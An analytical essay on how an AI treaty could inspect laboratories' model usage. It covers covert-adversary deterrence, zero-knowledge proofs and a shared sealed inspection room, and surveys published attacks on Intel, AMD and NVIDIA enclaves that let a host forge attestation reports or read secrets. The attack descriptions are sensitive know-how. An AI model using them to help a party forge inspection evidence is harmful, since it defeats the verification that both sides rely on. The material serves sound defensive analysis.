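### A cheater who has to stay hidden

Cankaya does not claim that his system would stop every violation. He relies on the idea of a covert adversary, from a paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell called *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary will cheat if it can get away with it but badly wants to avoid getting caught. It is deterred if

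probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

With a 95% chance of detection, the loss from being caught need only be slightly larger than the gain to deter cheating. If the cheater limits violations to 0.1% of the work and faces 300 checks, the chance of detection falls to 26%, and the loss must be nearly four times the gain.

Defence is much easier if a cheating state wants to avoid discovery. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered can try every method as often as it likes, but a covert one has to stay hidden every time, so several imperfect checks may be enough. The assumption seems reasonable for a state that values the agreement. It is weaker for one that expects a decisive lead from cheating, because the likely penalty is that the agreement collapses and the rival starts racing again, and by then the cheater may be too far ahead to care.

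A cheater may also be able to deny cheating, since a hash mismatch could come from fraud, a bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If one check in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, 10,000 checks a day would produce ten false alarms. If a state treated every false alarm as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but ignoring them would give the cheater an excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to learn the usual faults through testing and to agree on a procedure that discloses more and more until the cause is clear. He does not specify the procedure, though much of the deterrence depends on it.

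He also concedes that an attacker could build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret, then use only the attacks that worked reliably. That would lower the real chance of detection without the defender knowing.

### Proofs instead of a room

Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The inspected party proves that it knows some secret *w* for which

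C(x, w) = y

where C is a calculation that both sides know, and x and y are its public input and output. In an inspection, x could be the hashes that the inspecting party already holds, w the model's weights and the conversations behind the hashes, and y a confirmation that everything matches. The inspecting party can check the proof on its own computer at home, and none of its devices ever handles the secret data.

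The difficulty is how much computation the proof takes. Cankaya reports that one system, ZKML, took about an hour to make a proof for a model of only 81 million parameters, using 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. zkLLM, a much faster system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same GPU could do the pass itself in well under a second, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long, or more. According to a survey that Cankaya cites, specialised hardware should make proofs ten to a hundred times faster, but zkLLM already has some of that gain because it uses a GPU.

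Sampling makes this amount of computation more manageable. At 803 seconds per proof, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the example fleet, can produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of those proofs failed, the violating share would be below 0.028% with 95% confidence. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same result. He extrapolates from tests on models of at most 13 billion parameters, so the estimate could be far off.

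Those figures are for proving that the declared model gave the declared output. To prove that the output also broke no rule, the inspected party would have to prove the inspector's run as well, which could easily double the work. Most of these systems also require the model's architecture to be public, and a laboratory would probably want to keep that secret. Researchers have found a way to hide it for one family of image-recognition models, but their method reveals roughly how large the model is. Finally, the proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded decimals, and nobody has yet reproduced a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof.

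Nuclear researchers have also looked for ways to inspect without having to agree on whose computer to trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method by Scott Kemp and colleagues that hides a warhead's design with a physical hash, which needs no electronics or software. However, there is no obvious physical equivalent for a file of training logs.

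Zero-knowledge proofs suit cases where one side holds all the secrets. If the inspecting party has secret tests, the other side cannot run them alone, and the two would need secure multi-party computation. Each side splits its data into random-looking shares, and their computers process the shares together, exchanging messages throughout. A 13-billion-parameter model does about 13 billion multiplications per token, so the amount of computation and communication would be enormous. Neither of Cankaya's plans uses multi-party computation.

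### What the sealed room still needs

For now, the scheme depends on the room, which has to run large AI models. That requires the kind of computer that Cankaya says rivals can't both trust, and that even its owner may struggle to secure. He proposes splitting each group of machines in two. A small, simple computer, the instructor, holds the inspected party's claimed result. It sends only the inputs to a fast AI chip, the executor, and compares what comes back with the claim. A tampered executor doesn't receive the claimed result, so it can match the claim only by doing the calculation properly.

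This method can confirm a calculation, but it may not work for a judgement. Nobody knows beforehand whether a conversation breaks the rules, so the instructor has no known answer to check against, and a tampered executor could answer "compliant" every time. The only protection left is that the other groups of machines would have to give the same wrong answer. If they all used chips from one maker, a single back door might be enough to make them do so.

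Truly separate chips may be hard to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC is Taiwanese, so even most American AI chips don't meet the rule that a state should trust only what it made at home. The room checks small samples and has no customers waiting, so it could use slower chips from older factories. That would help more with the small instructors than with a large model.

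The three groups also have to produce identical answers, but different chips add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. Cankaya would have the inspected party record its hardware, its software versions, how it split the model between chips and how many requests each chip handled at once. Another machine can then use these records to reproduce the original rounding exactly. He has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using software he has not yet made fast. The inspector's rounding would have to be reproduced in the same way, because otherwise the machines could give different answers in a borderline case. Rowstron's inspector sometimes changed its answers to vague questions, and in the sealed room a disagreement like that would block the answer and start an investigation.

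A disagreement can also leak information. The inspecting party's machine could be programmed to give a wrong answer, and the missing result would carry one bit out of the room. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. A few bits could well answer one important question about a military project, though the warning seems overcautious for a model's weights, which run to trillions of bits.

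Secret tests are also hard to accommodate. All three groups must run the same inspection, so the tests have to go into the inspected party's machine, in its own building. The seal on the room would have to protect each side's secrets from the other.

Guards remain essential, and sensors have to detect stray radio signals and sound. The inspecting party's programmable computer sits in that room with the rival's secrets in memory, and Cankaya lists powering it securely as an unsolved problem. Each data centre would need such a room, unless the owner agreed to send its data to a shared one. This requires at least as much guarding as the neutral data centre, but nobody has to take the other side's processors apart.

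The system also needs a filter that strips hidden messages from network traffic, and nobody has built one in the simple, fixed hardware that a treaty would require. It is unclear how much of an AI data centre's ordinary traffic anyone could explain by repeating the centre's calculations. Training is harder to monitor than answering requests, because it moves far more data between machines.

Waiting for all this would take some time, but a state that skipped it would depend on a foreign chip. The two approaches can be combined. Cankaya accepts seals, PUFs and signing keys as useful extra layers, as long as they are not the only defence against tampering. After eight years of work on warheads, Norway and the United Kingdom similarly recommended a system of many elements, any of which might be weak by itself. All three groups of computers in the sealed room could run their software in enclaves.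 An attacker who broke one enclave would still have to get the stolen data out of the room or make the other machines agree to a false answer.

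## Can whoever holds the machine break it?

The host is the party best placed to break an enclave, so the damage depends on who the host is.

| Host | What it could do with a broken enclave | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected party | Answer "compliant" whatever the logs contain, and read the secret tests | Inspecting party |
| Inspecting party | Read all the logs, and invent a violation | Inspected party |
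| Cloud company | Any of the above, most plausibly in secret agreement with one side | The other side |

The inspected laboratory would worry about its logs leaking, since they could never be made secret again. Its rival would worry about a false "compliant", which may do less lasting harm but which the rival might never discover. Running the inspection on both sides' machines and comparing the answers would expose a forged answer, but it would also put the logs on the rival's machine.

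Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers published four attacks that a host could carry out cheaply: BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All four go through the memory modules, the removable boards that hold a server's working data.

### Encryption that repeats itself

In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the technology news site Ars Technica traces Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail to one design choice, the repeating memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server chips. This encryption is deterministic, which means that the ciphertext depends on only three things:

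ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

Suppose the inspector stores its provisional verdict at a fixed address, writing 0 until it finds a violation and 1 from then on. Someone watching the memory connections cannot decrypt the 0, but sees the same ciphertext each time the inspector writes it. When the ciphertext changes, the watcher can guess that the inspector has found a violation. The chips encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, so the signal is clearest when the rest of the block stays the same.

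A watcher can also match ciphertexts to values it can guess, which Intel describes as creating a dictionary. This works for data with few possible values, such as settings and small numbers. Ordinary text from a training log would be much harder to read this way.

Cryptographic keys also seem too random for a dictionary, but the programs that use them can reveal them. To sign a message, a program may look up entries in a small table in an order that depends on a secret number. Encryption hides the entries but gives each one a recognisable ciphertext. Someone who can follow the lookups can work out the secret number, and from it the signing key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel attestation key by watching the chip sign a single report.

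Intel's optional check value probably would not prevent this. It is computed from the ciphertext, the address and a key, so it detects changes to the data but not someone who only watches it.

### Four attacks in eleven months

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone with physical access could watch which memory addresses a processor used. The addresses were unencrypted, and their pattern revealed information about the enclave's work. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper as putting the equipment cost at about $170,000, and show that hobbyists can now build an interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The lower price matters a lot to cloud customers, who have more possible attackers to worry about, but less for an inspection between governments, which could always have afforded the expensive equipment.

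BadRAM exploits a small chip on each memory module that reports the module's capacity to the processor. If the reported capacity is too large, some addresses lead to the same physical memory as others, and the host can reach an enclave's memory through a duplicate address that the processor does not protect. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) broke the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP and needed access to the module only once. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, a host that controls the operating system might not have to open the machine if the module leaves that chip unlocked. On Intel's processors, the attack exposed only the pattern of writes, according to heise online's *BadRAM*.

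AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and records the result in the attestation report. The researchers confirmed that this solved the problem, according to SecurityWeek. Less than a year later, the same group published Battering RAM, which uses an interposer to create the duplicates after the start-up check. A verifier would presumably still receive a report that the check had found nothing wrong. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, says the device costs less than 50 euros and that the team used it to extract sensitive information from protected servers.

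WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers that read memory traffic without changing it. WireTap obtained an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the faster memory in current servers. The attacker must also control the operating system. That requirement would stop many thieves, but a host already has this control.

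| Attack | Processors affected | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | A way past SEV-SNP's attestation | Firmware repair |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Interposer, plus control of the host's software | About $50 | Secrets from enclave memory | Outside the threat model |
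| WireTap, September 2025 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Interposer, plus control of the host's software | Second-hand electronics | An SGX attestation key | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Intel Xeon 6, fifth-generation AMD EPYC | Interposer, plus control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside AMD virtual machines | Outside the threat model |

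These results weaken one proposed defence for inspections, running the same program on several makers' enclaves and comparing the answers. This would still help if one maker had planted a back door, but it would help much less against a host with an interposer, because Intel's and AMD's chips share the same weakness.

### A forged report that passes every check

TEE.fail matters most for an inspection because it lets an attacker forge the evidence the inspecting party relies on, even on current hardware. Ars Technica reports that it works against every Intel processor that supports TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines with the status "UpToDate", which means that a machine has its security updates. They could then sign any report on any computer, without an enclave.

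If the host of an Intel server had such a key, it could forge a report to pretend that it was running the agreed inspector, and the report would pass each of the verifier's checks.

| What the verifier checks | Why the forged report passes |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to Intel | The key is genuine, and Intel certified it |
| Intel has not revoked the key | Nobody has told Intel about the theft |
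| The firmware is recent | The key came from a fully updated machine |
| The measurement matches the agreed program | Both sides know the right value, so the host copies it |
| The report contains the verifier's nonce | The host waits for the nonce before signing |
| The report contains the hash of the inspector's public key | The host generated the key pair itself |

The nonce prevents a host from reusing an old report, but not from signing a new one. Reproducible builds do not help either, because the host can put the correct measurement in a report about a program it never ran.

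If the inspecting party hosts the machine and has broken it, the inspected laboratory encrypts the key to its logs for what it thinks is the inspection software, and the inspecting party can read all the logs. If the inspected party is the host, it can get the secret tests in the same way and return "compliant". The Hacker News quotes the researchers on both dangers: "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output".

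A host could buy another server with the same kind of processor and steal its key, leaving the inspection server untouched. A verifier can reject that key by accepting reports from only one particular chip, because Intel's certificate ties each key to its chip. The host would then need the key from that chip. But Ars Technica also reports that the interposer can be removed once the attack has succeeded, so a laboratory that supplied the server could have taken its key before delivery, and an inspector who later opened the case would find ordinary memory modules.

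### What happens to GPUs and AMD servers

The attack also extends to the GPU that an inspector with a language model would need. NVIDIA's attestation report does not identify the virtual machine that the GPU is serving. Chuang and colleagues used this gap to pass off a report from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not need to own a GPU. Together with a forged Intel report, this let them run two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without enclave protection while attestation still succeeded. Ars Technica lists the Hopper H100 and H200 and the Blackwell B100 and B200 as affected. The research predates NVIDIA's Rubin systems, so it provides little evidence about them.

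*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) distinguishes enclaves that keep the attestation key in main memory, as Intel's do, from those that don't. AMD's secure processor signs the reports itself, so an interposer on the memory modules does not expose its key in the same way. However, researchers have extracted the root secret behind AMD's keys from third-generation EPYC chips using only software, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

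A host with an AMD server might not need the attestation key to forge an answer. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it protects only against the hypervisor, not an interposer. In Rowstron's design, the inspector signs each answer with a key it generates in the enclave. If the host could recover that key, it could run the genuine inspector, let it produce a genuine attestation and then sign a different answer.

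Software can reduce the repetition. The researchers propose storing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data, so that the ciphertext changes when the counter does. This would roughly double the memory needed, which might be acceptable for an inspector's keys and verdict, but the weights of a large model would need a great deal of extra memory.

The laboratories could write their own program this way, but they cannot rewrite the Intel enclave that certifies attestation keys. Even if Intel protected that enclave, the inspector could still be exposed. In an attack on Secret Network, a cryptocurrency platform that runs on SGX, Chuang and colleagues took a key directly from the platform's enclave without attacking the attestation system. Because all the machines shared a master key, breaking one exposed the whole network. An inspection that used several servers should therefore give each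 one its own keys.

### "Outside the threat model"

AMD offered no repair for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and it offered none for TEE.fail a month later. Intel told Ars Technica that full protection for memory would involve "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership" and that it was still looking for a better balance. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update, and Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware repair is "not realistic as of 2026".

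Asad and colleagues make the best case for the vendors, arguing that the new attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of scope. A vendor should promise only what its product can deliver, and the attacks succeeded where the vendors had said protection ended. AMD has also shown some willingness to extend its protection, as it added a check for duplicate addresses in direct response to BadRAM.

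This defends AMD and Intel against the charge of breaking a promise, but it doesn't help a customer who needs protection from the host, and some customers may not realise that they lack it. Ars Technica found that NVIDIA claimed to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic, in a post about keeping chat sessions confidential, wrote that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Those protections work against an attacker who removes the memory and analyses it elsewhere, but a reader could easily assume that they also cover an interposer. AI laboratories such as Anthropic might one day have to rely on a rival's enclave.

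The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a verifier who received a well-forged report would have no reason to suspect it.

Some cryptocurrency networks already face the problem that the two laboratories would face, because they let strangers run their servers and rely on attestation to keep them honest. One is BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum network. The researchers showed on a separate copy of the system that a dishonest operator could read other people's orders and profit from them without detection. After WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new machines and allowed only those on a list of trusted ones. An inspecting party can't choose its host in this way if its rival insists on holding the machine.

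### Cages, cameras and proof of location

The vendors also say that other defences can deal with physical attacks. AMD pointed Ars Technica to the "multiple layers of security" in a modern data centre, and NVIDIA said that physical controls, alongside protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. This is reasonable for a large cloud company's own buildings. Guards, locked cages and cameras make it hard for an outsider to open a server. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which an employee who replaces memory modules may not have.

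But a distant party cannot learn from attestation whether the server is in such a building. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Ars Technica that he could not tell whether a server was in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to close this gap using the Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component in many servers that records what software the machine started. The cloud company certifies this component, and the protocol checks that its records and the enclave's attestation come from the same machine. If they do, the verifier knows that the enclave is running in that company's data centre. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel servers on Google's cloud.

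Sakurai's *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, describes a simpler way to do something similar. The owner of a group of servers reads each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the ordinary attestation, then confirms that the identifier in it matches a certificate from an owner it trusts. A key stolen from a chip elsewhere would fail this test. The owner can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it suspects a problem, without waiting for the chipmaker. In tests, the extra check took five to ten milliseconds.

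Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD's signing keys for cloud companies partly serve the same purpose, since they show which company a report came from, but not which chip. Two laboratories that rented a server might therefore prefer these keys to the chip's own.

All these methods show who controls a machine, but none stops that party from attacking it. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines. If the inspected laboratory owned the server, the certificate would correctly identify the laboratory as the owner, which would confirm the rival's concern.

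### Which reply works between states

Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume that the data centre is a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They argue that a cloud company that attacked its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This argument is fairly convincing when the two parties are commercial laboratories. Neither could easily offer a large cloud company enough to risk its whole business, and the company's other customers give it a strong reason to keep its staff away from the memory modules. The choice of company still matters, since some cloud companies also develop AI and compete with the laboratories they would be hosting.

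Bribed employees are a bigger worry than the company that holds the machine, because they do not share its interest in its long-term reputation. TEE.fail's smaller device fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and Ars Technica describes an attack that takes three minutes. The laboratories would therefore have to rely on the company's internal controls, such as requiring two people to be present whenever someone opens a server.

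Between states, the argument from reputation is much weaker. A cloud company has offices, staff and data centres under some government's authority, and a government may value one military secret more than the company's future sales. The company also loses its reputation only if someone finds out. A state that distrusted the company could ask for one from a third country, but would still need some way to check how that company behaved.

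AMD and Intel do not claim to protect against an attacker with physical access to the machine. In an agreement between two states where one hosts the machine, the host is that attacker. It has the time, the money and full control of the operating system. A locked cage in the host's own building would not keep out the host's people, and cameras would help only if the other state could trust the footage.

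A jointly guarded data centre could provide the physical security the vendors assume, but only if the guards controlled the server from the moment its keys came into use. Sakurai notes that an owner can reset some of the information an attacker might later use to forge reports, and names a factory-reset function for SGX. The two states could do this reset together after delivery, examine the memory modules, and record the processor's identifier. From then on, each verifier would accept reports only from that processor, and neither side would open the case alone, even to replace a failed memory module.

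## Do software attacks end when the patch arrives?

Guards can keep people away from the memory modules, but a host can also attack an enclave through software. The attacks in this section require only control of the server's software, which every host has. Vendors can usually fix the flaws that allow these attacks with an update, whereas AMD and Intel have offered no fix for interposers. Whether an inspection is reliable still depends on what the host could do before the update and whether the chip can be trusted afterwards.

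### How an enclave leaks to its host

An enclave shares its processor with the host's programs, including the caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. The hypervisor also decides when the enclave runs. An attacker can use the shared caches or the control over timing to learn secrets without decrypting the memory.

The best-known leaks come from speculative execution. A processor saves time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the data stay in the cache, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. In 2018 researchers used this in the Foreshadow attack to read Intel's SGX enclaves. The following year, Plundervolt misused a software control for the processor's voltage to cause arithmetic errors inside an enclave. Gloria Z explains that the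 errors leaked keys. Both attacks fail on a machine with current firmware.

Later attacks target confidential virtual machines. Processors count events such as cache misses so that programmers can tune their software, and *Lost in the Pages* (2025) notes that SEV-SNP left as many as 228 of these counters visible to the hypervisor. If a program does extra work whenever one bit of a key is 1, the counts can reveal the key. On older AMD chips, the hypervisor can also see the repeating ciphertexts without an interposer.

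Hostile interrupts can change what a program does. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current task and run a short handling routine. The hypervisor can send interrupts to a virtual machine for events that never happened, so that the virtual machine's kernel runs a routine at a harmful moment.

| Type | Example | What it obtained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative execution | Foreshadow, 2018 | Memory of SGX enclaves, including attestation keys | New microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a processor |
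| Voltage manipulation | Plundervolt, 2019 | Keys from SGX enclaves | An update that locks the voltage control |
| Performance counters | CounterSEVeillance, 2025 | Cryptographic secrets from SEV-SNP machines | Virtualised counters on recent chips |
| Ciphertext patterns | CipherLeaks, 2021 | Secrets from encryption software on AMD machines | Ciphertext hiding on recent chips |
| Hostile interrupts | Heckler, 2024 | A way to corrupt programs in confidential virtual machines | Stricter isolation inside the virtual machine |

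A host can make many of these measurements more precise by interrupting the enclave after every instruction, which is called single-stepping. Intel added a defence to TDX that stopped all the single-stepping attacks then known. *TDXploit* describes how researchers learned to predict the defence's behaviour and could then single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was better than they could do without the defence.

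### From private report to refused version

Firmware flaws are more serious than most side channels because they can let the host change the inspector or forge its attestation. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked SEV-SNP during server start-up, when AMD's secure processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which keeps the hypervisor out of a virtual machine's memory. A host that controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware could send some of the table's entries to the wrong place, so that the table no longer protected the virtual machine. The host could then read and alter the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

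The researchers told AMD about the attack privately in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the company released repaired firmware for third-generation EPYC chips on 2 December. AMD's bulletins usually give the date on which server makers receive the firmware. The server makers still have to turn it into an update for each model, and the host has to install it and restart. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers published the attack in April 2026.

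The host might prefer not to install the patch, but attestation largely solves this problem because the signed report includes the firmware's security version number. For Fabricked on third-generation chips, AMD tells verifiers to require at least version 29 of the SEV-SNP firmware. A host that stays on version 28 gets no key to the logs. The verifier has to check the number correctly, and both laboratories have to raise their minimum soon after AMD publishes a new one.

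Attacks are sometimes published before the full fix is available. In November 2026 a team at ETH Zurich published Mior, another attack on the Reverse Map Table during start-up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD had dated one part of the fix 12 August but planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December, so owners who depended on their server maker for updates were still waiting when the details came out.

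Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, plus an attached device such as a graphics card, which a server that runs a language model already has. It broke into a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts, with ciphertext hiding switched on. It also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so that a genuine AMD chip signed a false report.

Other repairs have to be made inside the virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three side channels in AMD's fifth-generation chips that customers can close only by patching their operating systems and stopping and restarting their machines. A patch like this changes the inspector's measurement, so the two laboratories would have to rebuild the program, review the change and approve it again. Until they finished, they could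 either postpone inspections or run a version with a known flaw.

### The seed in the third-generation EPYC

AMD's version numbers are useful only if old firmware cannot pretend to be new. The chip ensures this by hashing the secret seed in its fuses a different number of times for each version. Leaving out a final step, the calculation is

secret for version v = the seed, hashed (255 − v) times

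The highest possible version is 255. Anyone who has the secret for version 10 can hash it to get the secret for version 9, but cannot reverse the hash to get the secret for version 11. A host that reinstalls old firmware, breaks it and steals its secret therefore still cannot forge a report from newer firmware. This protection fails if the host learns the seed.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how Muyan Shen and Yu Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted the seed from a third-generation EPYC processor with software alone. The first stage of their attack, MilanLaunchy, became public in May 2026. It lets the host run its own code on the secure processor by loading very old firmware, and it exploits a flaw that AMD acknowledged in 2021 without giving technical details. In the second stage, BadFuse, that code recovers the seed. AMD had prevented firmware from reading the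 fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two independent ways to exploit this.

The host needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which it can do through the server's remote management system. It can then sign a report for any program and any firmware version, even one AMD has not yet released. Researchers had obtained the same seed in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply, but they needed physical access.

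The demonstration covers only third-generation chips. Fourth- and fifth-generation chips check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it, and Shen and Qin list them as not vulnerable to the flaw used in the first stage.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage of the extraction a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021, and says it is impossible on modern firmware. It does not mention the seed. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD in April, and three weeks later AMD replied that no action was necessary because an attacker would have to use MilanLaunchy first.

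AMD is right that its current firmware does not contain the flaw, but the host chooses which firmware to install. The chip's earliest start-up code is fixed at manufacture and still accepts the old, flawed version. A host could install that version, take the seed, and then reinstall the current firmware. AMD's 2021 repair used version numbers to make such a downgrade useless, but stealing the seed removes that protection.

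A later update cannot restore trust in the chip, because it changes how many times the chip hashes the seed, and the thief can do the same calculation. A verifier also cannot tell whether somebody took the seed before the update. AMD could revoke the chip's certificate if it learned of the theft, but a careful thief would give it no reason to suspect one. The keys that AMD supplies to cloud companies would probably not help either, since the chip receives them over a channel that its own key protects.

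The sensible response is to refuse the whole generation of chips, which a verifier can do easily because AMD certifies each processor family separately. Replacing a few old servers would cost two laboratories very little, but they would have learned of the problem about five years after the chips went on sale.

### A maturing technology, or always one more flaw

Gloria Z argues that having many vulnerabilities does not show that an approach is fundamentally broken, since every complex system has bugs. Some of the record supports this. AMD's newer chips can block two whole types of leak, through ciphertext patterns and through performance counters. In February, AMD (2026) published a group of EPYC flaws that its own and outside audits had found, including a serious one in a debugging interface. The audits suggest that AMD is maintaining the product, since vendors do not usually pay for such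 work on products they neglect.

But some repairs have left closely related flaws in place. In just over a year, researchers published three attacks that corrupt the same table during start-up: RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes the attack as corrupting the chip's internal routing "yet again". Mior works on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked repair, so anyone who had found it early could have kept forging reports after that repair was installed.

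*SKYFALL*, published in the same week as Mior, has a similar history. It exploits gaps in the repairs for a group of speculative-execution flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, but they had altered its kernel to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker could use single-stepping instead.

Vendors' severity ratings are a poor guide to how much a flaw matters for an inspection. *StackWarp* describes how a host program running on the same core as a virtual machine can corrupt the machine's stack pointer, which helps it keep its place in a program. Researchers used this on fully patched fifth-generation AMD chips to recover a private key and get past a password check. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10, counting a small loss of integrity and no loss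 of confidentiality. Yet a host that recovered the key used to sign the inspector's answers could forge them.

A rough calculation shows why a state might usually have something in reserve:

average number of open flaws = flaws found per year × average years each stayed open

In 2026 researchers published three ways to forge SEV-SNP reports with software alone: Fabricked, the seed extraction and Mior. At that rate, if each flaw stays open for a year on average, about three are open at any time. One year is probably too short, given the age of the third-generation flaw, and the estimate leaves out unpublished flaws. But the three attacks do not all work on the same chips, and an open flaw is useful only to someone who has found it.

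Intel's record against software attacks that forge reports looks better, but this may partly reflect how hard its chips are to study. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel's start-up checks too, but gave up because the mechanism is secret and undocumented. A state with more time, or with access to Intel's designs, might be able to test them.

The answer seems to depend on the host. A commercial host would have to find a flaw itself or exploit a published one in the few months before the patch arrives, and regular patching is a good defence against such a host. A state can pay people to look for flaws and keep them secret. Shen and Qin, who work for a state institution, reported their attack to AMD, but an intelligence agency would have had good reason to keep it secret.

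Enclaves can still be useful between states, because the host needs control of the server's software to exploit such a flaw. In a jointly guarded building, the two sides could install the hypervisor and start-up firmware together and then lock out both sets of administrators. An unpublished flaw would then be much harder to exploit from outside. The two sides would have to arrange and check this themselves, because attestation does not measure the hypervisor.

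### Looking for flaws with language models

AI is making flaws easier to find. In its latest security review of Intel's TDX, Google used language models to look for vulnerabilities because the models had improved so much since its previous review. Two conventional code analysis tools had produced few findings. Google also tried the models on variant analysis, which means searching for flaws similar to a known one.

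Mior and Skyfall are roughly what a successful search for variants would produce, so faster variant analysis could matter a great deal. A vendor could use it to find a flaw's remaining variants before releasing a patch. An attacker could start from the same published flaw or from an old security bulletin. Shen and Qin needed extensive reverse engineering to turn AMD's brief 2021 notice into a working attack. A model that shortened this work would make old bulletins more useful to a host with old chips.

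For now this probably favours attackers. They can use a flaw on the day they find it, while a repair still takes months to pass through the chipmaker, the server maker and the host. Some flaws are in circuits or start-up code that no update can change. Over time the advantage may shift to defenders, particularly if the trusted code is small and open enough for both sides to search it thoroughly with the same models.

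An AI laboratory under inspection may have a better model for finding flaws than the chipmaker does, perhaps one it has not released. If the laboratory also hosts the machine, the people defending the enclave could have weaker tools than the people with a reason to break it.

### What the host could learn from an inspector at work

An answer-only inspector may output only a single bit, but a host that observes it running could learn much more through side channels.

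The tokenizer is probably the most exposed part of an inspector that uses a language model. It cuts text into short pieces and looks them up in tables before the model processes them. It usually runs on the CPU, even if the model runs on a protected GPU. Encryption hides the tables' contents, but the host can work out which entries the tokenizer looks up, and in what order. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this to reconstruct prompts inside an Intel TDX machine. According to *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the original text.

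Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that developers can prevent such attacks by following its guidance on side channels. This is true in principle, but Hornetz and colleagues point out that most developers have no practical tools to measure or close a leak.

The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which shuffles data and adds decoy accesses so that the access pattern reveals nothing about the contents. A simple version made the tokenizer 53 to 369 times slower. A better one made it about 19 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the model's first word. That delay would bother a chat customer but would hardly matter for a monthly inspection. Lee and colleagues removed most of it by keeping several shuffled copies of the tables and reshuffling some while others are in use. The host can still see roughly how long each text is.

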